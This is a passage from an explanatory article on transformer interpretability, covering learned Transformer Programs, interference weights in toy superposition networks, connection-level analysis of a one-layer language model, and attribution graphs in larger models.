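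Gradient descent makes small adjustments, so it cannot directly make an all-or-nothing choice between variables. Friedman and colleagues therefore let the model use mixtures of the options during training. Gumbel-Softmax sets the weights in each mixture by adding random noise to the options' scores, dividing them by a "temperature" and applying the softmax. Without the noise, options with scores of 1 and 0 get weights of 0.58 and 0.42 at the starting temperature of 3. At the final temperature of 0.01, the first option gets practically all the weight. After training, the software keeps the highest-scoring option for each choice and writes the model out as Python code.

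### Accuracy on small and larger tasks

Friedman and colleagues tested the programs on seven algorithmic tasks with at most 8 tokens, or 16 for the bracket tasks. They measured the share of output tokens that were correct. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained programs on the same tasks and also measured how often the whole answer was correct. The table gives the best program for each task, in percent:

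| Task | Tokens correct, Friedman and colleagues | Tokens correct, Lee and colleagues | Whole answers correct, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a sequence | 99.79 | 99.96 | 99.79 |
| Sort a sequence | 99.83 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Count each token's occurrences | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Count the distinct tokens that are equally frequent | 98.40 | 98.41 | 97.45 |
| Rank tokens by frequency | 75.69 | 82.89 | 16.45 |
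| Check brackets, one type | 99.30 | 99.89 | 98.60 |
| Check brackets, two types | 99.09 | 99.35 | 95.75 |

In 2023, ordinary transformers did better than Transformer Programs on most of these tasks. The exceptions were the two counting tasks, perhaps because the programs have a built-in counting module. Both kinds of model became less accurate with longer sequences and larger vocabularies, but the programs' accuracy fell more sharply. In the hardest setting, with the length and vocabulary size raised to 16, the gap exceeded 50 percentage points.

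The programs looked more competitive on language tasks. In finding the names of people, places and organisations in news text, a program had an F1 score of 76.1 and an ordinary transformer 70.5 (F1 combines precision and recall). On four text classification datasets, the two were within three points of each other. But the models were small, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and on three of the four datasets a classifier that ignores word order came within about two points of both.

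Friedman and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle was training, because they could write correct programs by hand that the method failed to learn. On the reversal task with 16 tokens and 16 symbols, a two-layer program trained from random settings got about 24% of tokens right. They then set the attention heads, and the choice of what the feed-forward module reads, to a correct solution and let training find the rest. Accuracy rose to between 81% and 99.9% in three runs. When they left one setting in the attention layers random, accuracy fell to between 14% and 44% for three of the four settings they tried.

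In *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025) tried to improve both the training method and the attention heads. Their programs reversed sequences with 99.99% accuracy at the original size, 83.11% at length 16, and 59.35% when the vocabulary also grew to 16. Sorting accuracy was still 87.6% at the largest size. The improvement over the original design is less certain. Their largest gain was on the second counting task, from a baseline of 66.78% to 91.81%, but that baseline is far below the 98.40% that Friedman and colleagues had reported. Lee and colleagues implemented the same changes and got worse results than their own baseline.

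The evidence suggests that this poor scaling comes from making the model's choices all-or-nothing, rather than from separate coordinates. Lee and colleagues tested an addition model partway through training, while its choices were still mixtures, and it got 90.5% of whole answers right. The program extracted from the same weights got 14.16%. Both versions write every output to its own coordinates, so the loss came from the all-or-nothing choices, which stop a head from reading a blend of several variables. Nichani and colleagues' disentangled transformer has no such restriction, so we can't infer much from these results about how well it would scale.

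### How readable the programs are

Having the code helped Lee and colleagues explain and fix an error in one program. The program, which counts occurrences, passed every sampled test but answered 6 when given seven copies of the same token. The code showed that the program had counted to seven correctly, but 7 was not among its possible answers because no training example had required it. After Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts, five retrained models correctly answered all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven tokens.

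The programs that rank tokens by frequency were much harder to understand. Given the sequence 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, one of them should have returned 4, 3, 1 but returned 4, 4, 1. Its final classifier chooses the second token by adding up every variable's contribution to the score of each possible answer. Without the variable that counts the 4s, 3 scored 15.894 and 4 scored 15.797. The count was correct, but its learned weights subtracted 8.584 from the score for 3 and only 1.445 from the score for 4, so the program repeated the 4.

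Lee and colleagues could explain this error, but they did not recover the whole algorithm. The program has 96 attention and feed-forward components and more than 2,000 lines of code. It is hard to follow because many components contribute to each answer, and some feed into others. Interference cannot be the cause, since none of the program's variables overlap in the stream. Even on simpler tasks, training often produced collections of rules of thumb. In a sorting program that Friedman and colleagues examined, for example, one head attended to a 1 for early positions and to a 4 for later ones.

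Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, get shorter programs by limiting each component further. In their Discrete Transformer, every variable is a single number, each head copies one number from one position, and each small feed-forward module normally combines two numbers. Software then searches for a formula that matches each module. For the task of deciding whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1, the extracted code simplifies to xₜ + xₜ₋₁ − 2xₜxₜ₋₁, which is correct. The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 integer tasks but almost completely wrong on one, which models motion in a magnetic field. Zhang and colleagues tested only small models and note that tasks that combine information from many positions may need more layers as the input gets longer.

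Researchers can sometimes recover a readable program from a small transformer without a special architecture, even though its layers share one residual stream. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrite an ordinary trained transformer as a RASP program, then use interventions to find a small part that is enough to do the task. They often recovered a simple program from small transformers that had learned to handle inputs longer than those in training.

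## A toy network whose intended weights are known

Olah and colleagues study interference weights in small artificial networks where, as in compiled models, the correct connections are known in advance. They choose these connections themselves, train a network to reproduce them through a narrow layer, and compare the learned connections with the chosen ones. They call their note very preliminary and ask readers to treat it like experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

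### An identity circuit in a narrow layer

The simplest of these is the network in which Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition. It maps n feature values, written x, to m coordinates, with m smaller than n, and back:

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b contains a learned bias for each output. The network both stores and reads feature i along the direction given by column i of W. Each feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error of x′.

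Olah and colleagues give the same network a second reading. Substituting the first equation into the second gives x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), which has the form of a single layer with an n × n weight matrix U = WᵀW. The network's task is to copy each feature to its own output, so the intended matrix is the identity, with 1 on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else. A layer with n² free weights could learn this exactly. The narrow network can't, because U has rank at most m and the identity has rank n. The entries of U are virtual weights between features, and h has the role of the residual stream. (Tracr's compression experiment produced a similar matrix, WWᵀ, from a known program.)

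Three features in two dimensions are enough to show the effect. Suppose that W stores them as unit vectors at 120 degrees to one another:

w₁ = (1, 0),  w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2),  w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The dot product of any two is −0.5, so U has the intended 1s on its diagonal but −0.5 in the six places where the intended weight is 0. With no bias, the network gives these outputs:

| Input x | Ux | Output x′ |
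|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The network recovers a single active feature perfectly, because ReLU removes the negative interference. It recovers two active features at half strength. When all three are equally active, their vectors cancel and h is zero, as it is when no feature is active. Shi and colleagues, who work through the same arrangement, point out that no decoder could tell these two inputs apart.

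When features are rare, this arrangement still has a much smaller expected error than storing two features and dropping the third, as in the earlier example of two features that share one number. The six unwanted weights are a side effect of this arrangement. Setting any one of them to zero would never increase the error, and would reduce it whenever the two features that weight connects are active together.

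Negative interference does little harm here because ReLU sets negative outputs to zero, and Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks tend to have negative rather than positive interference where possible. Five features in a plane can't avoid positive interference. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.31, so each active feature also partly activates its two neighbours. A negative bias can remove this, but it also weakens the real signal, and longer vectors only partly make up for that. With squared lengths of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, the network outputs 1 for a feature with the value 1 and 0 for its neighbours, but it outputs only 0.28 for a feature with the value 0.5.

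### Telling intended weights from interference

Olah and colleagues first trained this network with 100 features, 20 dimensions, and each feature active 2% of the time. Its matrix U has 10,000 entries, of which 100 should be 1 and 9,900 should be 0. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of n(n − m)/m on the sum of squared overlaps between n unit vectors in m dimensions. If the network stores all 100 features as unit vectors, this sum is at least 400, so an interference weight typically has a size of at least 0.2.

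To distinguish the intended weights from interference, Olah and colleagues trained a second network with a different random seed, which changes both the starting weights and the training examples. They plotted every weight in one network against the same weight in the other. The intended weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were independent of those in the other. This is because both networks approximate the same circuit, but their accidental overlaps depend on the random seed.

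Olah and colleagues deliberately stopped training early because the results then better matched observations from a real model. *Towards Monosemanticity*, the 2023 Anthropic study that reported those observations, used a sparse autoencoder to find features in the feed-forward layer of a one-layer transformer, then computed the virtual weight from each feature to each possible next token. These weights run through the layer's output and then the residual stream, where the features are packed more densely. A comparison of two such models had produced a plot similar to the one from the toy networks. When the toy networks were trained for longer, the intended weights agreed perfectly between seeds, while the interference weights became more structured but still differed.

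In this network a simple threshold would separate most of the intended weights from the rest, since the intended ones are all alike and fairly large. Real models are harder. *Towards Monosemanticity* describes a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, whose real weights and apparent interference weights overlap in size. To reproduce this, Olah and colleagues replaced the identity with a more complicated target:

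y = ReLU(Ax + v)

The narrow network now has separate matrices for writing and reading, so its virtual weights are the product of the two. In the paper's example, 128 features pass through 16 dimensions. The target matrix A has eight blocks of 16 × 16 along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. About a tenth of the entries within the blocks are nonzero, with random values between 0 and 1, so about 205 of the 16,384 virtual weights correspond to intended connections. Every entry of v is −0.1.

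Real and interference weights now overlap in size, for two reasons. Some intended weights are close to zero, so a real weight of 0.1 looks the same as a small interference weight. The interference is also severe, because each feature is active 30% of the time, so on average 38 features are active at once in a layer with 16 dimensions. The identity network averages two active features in 20 dimensions.

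Olah and colleagues had to search for settings that produced this behavior, and it disappeared when they trained the networks to convergence. The experiment therefore shows that weight superposition can produce the pattern seen in real models, but not how often it does.

Large interference weights can also be harmless. In another test, Olah and colleagues used two groups of 100 features and never activated features from both groups at once. The weights between the groups varied more than those within each group, and some were very large and negative. One would expect this if training puts the worst overlaps where they do the least damage. Someone who reads circuits from the largest weights may therefore find connections between features that never occur together.

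### Two definitions

The note defines interference weights in two ways. In the first, an interference weight is the observed weight minus the ideal weight, which is the weight the network would have if it could train all n² connections directly. If the ideal weight is 0.6 and the observed weight is 0.4, the interference is −0.2.

The second definition uses the loss, the error that training minimises. A virtual weight is real if removing it alone raises the loss, and interference if the loss falls or stays the same. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* applies this definition to a trained transformer.

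Both definitions classify the −0.5 weights in the three-feature example as interference, but they can disagree because the effect of removing a weight depends on which other weights remain. Suppose an output should ignore features 2 and 3, which usually occur together, but receives them with weights of 0.4 and −0.4. Both weights are pure interference by the first definition. But the negative weight usually cancels the effect of the positive one, so removing it would raise the loss, and the second definition classifies it as real.

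The ideal weights are also hard to determine outside a toy model. Olah and colleagues warn that a network given n² free weights might learn connections the narrow one did not have, or use the extra capacity to mix its features in new ways.

Neither definition is practical for a large model. Anthropic trains transcoders with tens of millions of features, and even 10 million features have 10¹⁴ possible connections. Olah and colleagues therefore tested four cheaper ways to find the real weights in a toy model:

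- the size of the weight;
- its average effect on its target (expected attribution);
- the same effect with more emphasis on cases where the target is large (target-weighted attribution);
- how often the weight has any effect.

Olah and colleagues counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. The proxies looked much more promising when measured by how much of the total loss effect they captured than by how many real weights they found. The real weights that the proxies miss therefore mostly have little effect on the loss. However, the total adds up the effects of removing each weight alone, so it doesn't show how well the network would work with all the rejected weights removed together.

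Recovering the ideal weights the way compressed sensing recovers a sparse signal from a few measurements would require each weight in the narrow network to be a sum of contributions from the ideal ones, which isn't always true. Suppose a network must double two features and stores them in one coordinate as h = x₁ − x₂. A single weight of 2 is enough, because the positive part of 2h is 2x₁ and the negative part is 2x₂. Adding the contributions of the two ideal weights, each equal to 2, would give 4 instead.

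### What a wider layer changes

The most direct way to reduce interference in the toy model is to widen h. *The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026) repeated Elhage and colleagues' experiment with 5 and 20 dimensions. The table pairs runs with equally rare features. The last column measures how many features share each dimension, averaged over the stored features.

| Share of time active | Features in the data | Width | Features stored | Mean overlap (absolute cosine) | Features per dimension |
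|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 5 | 16 | 0.333 | 3.2 |
| 5% | 100 | 20 | 41 | 0.052 | 2.2 |
| 2% | 40 | 5 | 16 | 0.333 | 3.2 |
| 2% | 200 | 20 | 46 | 0.068 | 2.5 |

The mean overlap fell to between a fifth and a sixth of its earlier value, but this exaggerates the improvement. If 40 features form 20 opposite pairs in 20 dimensions, each one overlaps completely with its partner and not at all with the other 38. The mean overlap is only 0.026, even though every feature shares its dimension with another. The last column is more informative because it equals 1 plus the total squared overlap with all other features, relative to the feature's own strength. That total fell from 2.2 to between 1.2 and 1.5. The wider networks used much of their extra room to store more features. These results come from single runs with one random seed.

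Elhage and colleagues had found a stronger form of the same tendency. When there were many more features than dimensions, doubling the width doubled the number of features learned. The number of features per dimension depended on how rare the features were, not on the width. If language models also have far more features available than they can store, a wider stream may be just as crowded as a narrow one.

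Individual directions still overlap less in a wider stream. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built from artificial features, reports that this overlap depends much more on the stream's width than on the number of features. It estimates that 16,384 features in 768 dimensions have about as much pairwise interference as a billion features in 2,000 dimensions.

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) looked for this effect in open language models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families. They examined the output matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary and turns the final residual stream into scores for the next token. The mean squared overlap between rows was roughly proportional to 1/d, where d is the stream width, so quadrupling the width roughly halves the typical overlap.

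The data from this measurement are noisy enough that Liu and colleagues did not fit a line to them. Random directions also have a mean squared overlap of 1/d, so the result doesn't show that training arranges the rows especially well. The measurement also covers only the last read from the stream. The vocabulary stays about the same size when the stream gets wider, but the number of features inside the model may change.

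Nalagatla and colleagues suggest that real transformers are not under the kind of pressure that creates superposition in the toy model, partly because the signs of different coordinates in real models share almost no information. But coordinates can also look nearly independent when thousands of overlapping directions are spread evenly across a wide stream. Liu and colleagues conclude that language models are in strong superposition. Their evidence is more direct, at least for the output matrix, where every token has a substantial row and there are far more tokens than coordinates.

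Liu and colleagues also controlled the amount of superposition in their toy models with weight decay, a training rule that shrinks weights. With strong weight decay, a network stored only the most common features, with little overlap. With weaker or negative decay, it stored all the features and had a lower loss at the same width. In the networks that stored everything, the loss also fell roughly in inverse proportion to the width for a wide range of feature frequencies. The language models' losses fit a similar curve, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, after Liu and colleagues allowed for a part that does not depend on model size. This match doesn't prove that interference causes the loss, partly because the wider models in these families are usually deeper too. But the toy results suggest that suppressing overlap without adding width would make a model worse.

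### Overlap where there is room to avoid it

Extra width can remove overlap only if training uses it. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024), Lecomte and colleagues found neurons that mix features even in networks with enough neurons for every feature, which they call incidental polysemanticity. Two features may by chance start out most strongly connected to the same neuron, and training then strengthens both connections. Either regularisation or noise in the neurons' activity can have this effect.

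The loss may not push the network to separate two features that share a neuron. If one makes the neuron positive and the other makes it negative, the network can recover either feature exactly when it occurs alone, so using a spare neuron would not lower the error on those inputs. Sharing causes errors only on the rare inputs that contain both features.

Adding neurons reduces collisions between features only slowly. With n features and m neurons, any two features start out closest to the same neuron, and so collide, with probability 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and in about half of the collisions the two features have opposite signs and can stay on the same neuron, which leaves roughly n²/(4m) lasting collisions. For 256 features, the estimate is 64 lasting collisions with 256 neurons and four with 4,096. Reducing it to one would take about 16,000 neurons, or 64 per feature.

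This mechanism may be weaker in the residual stream, where the architecture does not push each feature towards a single coordinate. Still, it shows that overlap in a trained network doesn't prove that the network had too few dimensions for its features.

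## A one-layer language model with every connection written out

Olah and colleagues could tell which weights in their toy networks were wrong because they had chosen the right ones themselves. Nobody chooses the weights in a language model, so researchers have to judge each one by its effect on the predictions. Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic did this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, using a transformer small enough for them to write out every connection. To their knowledge, they were the first to identify a specific interference weight in a trained transformer by measuring its effect on the loss.

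### From 2.9 million parameters to 331 million connections

The model has a single layer with four attention heads and 1,024 neurons. Its residual stream has 256 coordinates, a third as many as GPT-2 small's, and its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens. Of its 2.9 million parameters, 2.1 million are in the token vectors and the output matrix. Turner and colleagues trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and code, and the loss was still falling when they stopped. They left out normalisation, so the virtual weights are the same for every input.

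Because neurons tend to be polysemantic, Turner and colleagues describe the feed-forward layer using a transcoder's 4,096 units rather than the layer's neurons. Each unit stays at zero unless its input passes a learned threshold. The transcoder imitates the layer imperfectly, so they add the remaining error back to the model's output so that the rewritten model matches the original exactly. This correction isn't part of any particular connection, and their measurements don't cover it. Shi and colleagues note that, in general, weights computed from a transcoder are properties of the transcoder. These weights describe the original model only to the extent that the two agree, and there is no bound on how much the transcoder's error can affect them.

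The rewritten model's input is a one-hot code for the token and another for its position, 4,096 + 1,024 = 5,120 coordinates in all. Its output is a score, or logit, for each possible next token. Six families of virtual weights connect the parts:

| From | To | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Current token or position | Logit | 20,971,520 |
| Current token or position | Transcoder unit | 20,971,520 |
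| Transcoder unit | Logit | 16,777,216 |
| Token or position a head attends to | Logit | 83,886,080 |
| Token or position a head attends to | Transcoder unit | 83,886,080 |
| Token or position as query | Token or position as key | 104,857,600 |

The last three families have a separate set of weights for each of the four heads. The total is 331,350,016, or 115 for every parameter of the original model.

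This essentially applies the equivalence theorem's translation to a trained language model. Under the appending rule, the four heads would widen the stream from 5,120 to 25,600 coordinates and the transcoder units would add another 4,096, whereas the original model performs the same computation with 256 coordinates.

The written-out connections still depend on each other. The weight from a token to a logit is the dot product of the token's vector and the logit's output direction. All 21 million direct weights to the logits are computed from 2.1 million trained numbers and a fixed code for the positions, so training can't change one weight without changing many others.

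### Measuring what a connection does

Turner and colleagues ask two questions about each weight. The first is how much it changes the model's predictions, which they call its effectiveness:

effectiveness = ½ E[aᵀFa],  F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

Here a is the vector of the weight's contributions to the logits, p is the vector of the model's probabilities for the next token, and E is an average over about 537 million tokens of text. The product aᵀFa is the variance of the contributions when tokens are weighted by their probabilities. A weight that raised every logit equally would have an effectiveness of zero, as it should, since the softmax ignores such a change. Effectiveness estimates, in nats, how far removing the weight moves the predicted distribution.

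If a weight w feeds a single logit, the formula reduces to ½w²E[s²p(1 − p)], where s is the activity of the source and p is the probability of the logit's token. Suppose a weight of 3 feeds a token with a probability of 0.0001, and a weight of 1 feeds a token with a probability of 0.3. When both sources are active with s = 1, the larger weight has an effectiveness of 0.00045 nats, and the smaller weight has an effectiveness of 0.105 nats, more than 200 times as much.

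For each weight that feeds a transcoder unit, Turner and colleagues recompute the unit's activity without that weight's contribution. This method counts the effect of negative weights that keep a unit switched off, which a simple proportional estimate would leave out.

The second question is whether the weight makes the predictions better. Its helpfulness is the average rise in loss when it alone is removed, so a harmful weight has a negative value. For a weight that feeds one logit, the change in loss on a given token is exactly

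log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + swy

where y is 1 if that logit's token comes next and 0 otherwise. Take the weight of 1 again, with p = 0.3. If the token comes next, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.79. If another token comes next, removing it lowers the loss by 0.21. If the model's estimate of 30% is correct, the average is a rise of 0.09, so the weight is helpful even though it makes the prediction worse 70% of the time. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, and Turner and colleagues needed up to a billion tokens to find out which effect was larger.

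The two measurements are closely related. When sw is small, the exact formula gives approximately

helpfulness ≈ w E[s(y − p)] + effectiveness

The first term depends on how the loss would change if training could adjust this one weight. If training could adjust every virtual weight separately, and continued until no adjustment helped, that term would be zero. Effectiveness is never negative, so no weight to a logit would then be harmful on the training text. Any harmful weight there must result from connections sharing parameters or from unfinished training. Both are possible in this model, which makes it harder to attribute every harmful weight to the narrow stream.

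### "IN" and "utions"

The main example in the paper is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, a neurotransmitter, written in capitals as in some of the paper titles in the training data. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E", but none of the three paths through the model ranks "E" first. The direct path from the current token and its position gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely", and the feed-forward path to "ATION", which would produce ACETYLCHOLINATION. The model predicts "E" because all three paths give it a fairly high score.

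The largest direct weight from the token "IN" goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. For this weight y is always 0, so removing it can only lower the loss. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN", because the other paths keep the probability of "utions" very low. When Turner and colleagues ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, the weights to "T" and "E" came first and second, and the others near the top also went to plausible endings in capitals.

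We should expect some accidental matches like this. Two random directions in 256 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.06, but the best match among 4,096 random output directions would have a cosine of about 0.22. Training pushes the weight to "utions" down only in proportion to the probability of "utions", which is already tiny. Changing the vector for "IN" or the output direction for "utions" would also disturb thousands of other connections.

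The example is useful because the units at both ends are ordinary tokens, so an imperfect transcoder can't be responsible for the interference. The interference also depends little on adding the outputs of different components. Even if the heads and the feed-forward layer had their own coordinates, the 4,096 token vectors would still share only 256 coordinates. Separate coordinates might help indirectly, because the output matrix could then use a different direction for each component's output, whereas all three paths now share a single output direction for "utions". But the limited width seems to be the more basic cause.

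Large weights are misleading for some units but not for others. One transcoder unit responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights go to the bytes that begin Chinese characters and to the East Asian full stop. These weights are helpful, and ranking by effectiveness hardly changes the list. Another unit responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, yet its largest weights go to tokens in Arabic script. Ranking by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down the list but leaves some harmful weights mixed with the helpful ones.

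In a third unit, several large weights together give a misleading picture of what the unit detects. It responds strongly to line breaks in blocks of code declarations, yet its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text. Position also reaches the unit through the attention heads, and the two contributions nearly cancel. The remainder is roughly constant and at most about 30% of what the unit needs to become active, so the large weights are not good evidence that the unit detects position. The most effective inputs include negative weights from spaces and other whitespace that isn't a line break. Attention to nearby code excites the unit at this whitespace as well as at line breaks, and the negative weights stop it from responding there.

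### How many connections matter

Turner and colleagues then measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights across the whole model, chosen to include many with extreme effectiveness. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle range, but only helpful ones appeared at the top. In every family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. The sizes of the virtual weights showed no such consistent gap.

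So training seems to get the connections that matter most right and leave errors in the rest. That fits the relation between the two measurements, in which a weight can be harmful only if the first term is negative and larger in magnitude than the weight's effectiveness.

Effectiveness is also a good guide to which weights one can remove together. Turner and colleagues removed weights from the least effective upwards and measured the loss on new text:

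| Weights removed | Weights left | Weights left per original parameter | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 63 | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 34 | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 million | 17 | 0.070 |

The full model's loss is 3.38 nats, versus 8.32 for guessing uniformly among the 4,096 tokens, so a rise of 0.070 is only 1.4% of the model's improvement over guessing. Removing the smallest weights first worked far worse at every level. However, when Turner and colleagues kept only 1% of the weights, about as many as the original model has parameters, the predictions became much worse.

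The remaining 50 million weights are far too many for a person to read, and only some of them are harmful. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had a positive average helpfulness and 12.7% were dead, which leaves about 40% with a negative average. Many of these averages are too close to zero to be statistically significant, but tens of percent of the weights were significantly helpful. That is tens of millions of connections in a one-layer model.

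The total effect is much more concentrated. In the sample, 2.43% of the weights accounted for 90% of the summed helpful effect, and 13.6% accounted for 99%. The harmful effects summed to 8% of the helpful ones. If the sample is representative, about 8 million weights would account for 90% of the helpful effect in the whole model, or fewer than three for each original parameter.

The missing 10% matters. Scaled up from the sample to all 331 million weights, the helpful effects total about 6.1 nats and the harmful ones about 0.5. Losing 10% of the helpful total would then raise the loss by about 0.6 nats, enough to cut the typical probability of the right token by 45%. Losing 1% would raise it by about 0.06, close to the increase measured when only the most effective 15% of weights are kept. Removing the harmful weights would offset some of this increase. These figures are rough because a few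 weights dominate the sums and the effects of single weights do not simply add up. For example, the net total of 5.6 nats exceeds the 4.94-nat gap between the model and uniform guessing.

Testing one weight at a time has the same weakness here as in the toy network. Two weights can each look important even though they cancel each other, as the position inputs to the line-break unit nearly do. Weights that do the same job can each look unnecessary.

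*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by learning which weights to keep together. The method was applied to a copy of Olah and colleagues' toy network with 128 features, except that the write matrix was kept fixed. Each training step picks a random number k, keeps roughly the k weights with the highest scores, removes the others and adjusts the scores to reduce the loss. The resulting ranking separated useful weights from interference much better than the easily computed proxies that Olah and colleagues had tried. Some pruned versions had a lower loss than the full network.

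Turner and colleagues suspect that no scoring method will do much better than effectiveness in their model, but they base this on the helpfulness of single weights. The toy result suggests that a joint ranking might find a smaller set of weights, although nobody knows whether it would work as well in a language model.

### The choice of units

Turner and colleagues blame the remaining density mainly on the units they used to describe the model. A simple rule can require many weights in one set of units and very few in another. Suppose 500 tokens usually end a word, and any of 1,000 others can begin the next one. Connecting each token in the first group directly to each token in the second takes 500,000 weights. Adding an intermediate unit for "a word has just ended" reduces this to 1,500 weights, with 500 into the unit and 1,000 out of it.

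This seems at least as plausible as interference. In real text, many different tokens can follow the same one, so a complete table of which tokens follow which would be dense in any architecture, including one with separate coordinates for every component. The helpful weights also outnumber the trained parameters, so they can't all be independent facts about the model. Many must result from the same few rules, which better units might represent directly.

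Nobody has found those units yet. The transcoder still has several polysemantic units, and Turner and colleagues think the four heads are probably polysemantic too. Some researchers split a network's parameters into components instead of splitting its activations into features. But components that interact through the stream also have virtual weights, and Turner and colleagues expect similar interference there. *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* describes another approach, which masks virtual weights during training so that each replacement unit depends on only a few earlier ones.

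Interference in this model misleads anyone who reads the largest weights first, but removing it still leaves a dense model. If Turner and colleagues are right about the units, separating the outputs of different components would not be enough to make the model readable either.

A one-layer model is also easier to analyse in some respects. Its transcoder units connect only to the logits, and no head reads another head's output. In a deeper model, units also connect to later units and heads read the output of earlier heads, and the number of paths multiplies with every layer. Most models also use normalisation, so their virtual weights do not have a fixed strength.

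### Unused connections in larger models

The evidence from larger models is less direct, because measuring the helpfulness of every weight would take far too much computation. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) instead checked whether the two units joined by a connection were ever active together. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model released in 2024, and an 18-layer research model called 18L. Their units come from cross-layer transcoders. Each unit reads the stream at one layer and contributes to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones.

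*Circuit Tracing* took 1,000 units that were active on addition problems and computed all their virtual weights to other units. It then searched about 150 million tokens for cases in which both ends of a connection were active. The search found no such cases for most of the smallest weights. More surprisingly, it also found none for a significant share of the largest positive weights, those beyond the 99.9999th percentile. Turner and colleagues attribute this observation to Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the appendix of *Circuit Tracing* presents it as evidence about 18L.

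An unused weight may not be interference. The two units may be active together in text outside the sample, or a strong negative weight may keep them from ever being active together. Ameisen and colleagues call the result suggestive, which seems fair. It shows that large weights can go unused, but not that the narrow stream causes them.

They also tried to correct the weights with target-weighted attribution, one of the proxies that Olah and colleagues later tested in their toy network. If V is the virtual weight from unit i to unit j, and aᵢ and aⱼ are their activities, the corrected weight is

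V × E[aᵢaⱼ]/E[aⱼ]

The fraction is the average activity of the source, weighted by how active the target is. Suppose that when a target is active, its source has an activity of 1 in one case out of 100 and 0 in the rest. If the target is equally active each time, a virtual weight of 2 shrinks to 0.02. A weight of 0.05 whose source has an activity of 1 every time stays at 0.05, so it now ranks higher.

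One unit in 18L promotes the names of games, and many of its largest raw weights connected it to unrelated units. After the correction, many more of the top connections made sense, including one with a unit for ultimate frisbee. But some extremely small weights also moved near the top because the units they connect were so often active together. The corrected list therefore reflects the data as well as the weights, and *Circuit Insights* (2025) says this dependence on the dataset limits its reliability. The correction also handles inhibition poorly, which would be a problem for a unit like the one that detects line breaks.

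### Explaining one prompt at a time

Olah and colleagues write that avoiding interference weights was their primary motivation for studying attribution graphs, which describe how a model handles a single prompt. The nodes of such a graph are the prompt's tokens, the active transcoder units, the possible outputs and the transcoder's errors. The edge from a source s to a target t has strength aₛwₛₜ, where aₛ is the activity of the source and wₛₜ is the virtual weight between them, including paths through attention heads. If the source is inactive, the edge is zero however large the weight.

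Counting only active units removes nearly all possible connections. The largest transcoder for 18L has 10 million units, but on average only 88 are active at a given token, and 88 units can form at most 3,828 pairs. Even short prompts still produce millions of edges, because units also connect across tokens. Ameisen and colleagues therefore keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the likely outputs. This pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the amount of behaviour explained by about 20%.

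For example, 18L completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to units that promote each word's initial in the right position, and from those units to "DAG". When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the units for one of these words, the units for its initial also weakened.

An attribution graph can still contain interference if both ends of a connection are active. In the ACETYLCHOLINE example, "IN" is present and its weight to "utions" changes the logit. The graph would omit this edge only because "utions" is such an unlikely output. Interference that noticeably changes a prediction belongs in the graph, because it is part of how the model produced that output.

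To make the connections linear, Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns and the normalisation fixed at their values for the prompt. The graph can therefore show what information a head moved, but not why the head attended where it did. The transcoder may also reach the right answer by a different computation from the model's. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one unit on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first unit from the model. In a separate test, after the same disturbance, the responses of the transcoder version and the original model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later and diverged further in later layers.

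A graph for one prompt also doesn't show whether the model uses the same mechanism on other prompts. As a compromise, Ameisen and colleagues studied two-digit addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and keeping only the units that were active on at least ten of them. This removed units unrelated to addition but left the weights unchanged. Most of the raw virtual weights between the remaining units were interpretable, even without correcting for how often the units were active together. Units that detect the numbers being added feed others that work like entries in an addition table, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, which promotes answers ending in 5.

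## Erasing earlier outputs in a four-layer model

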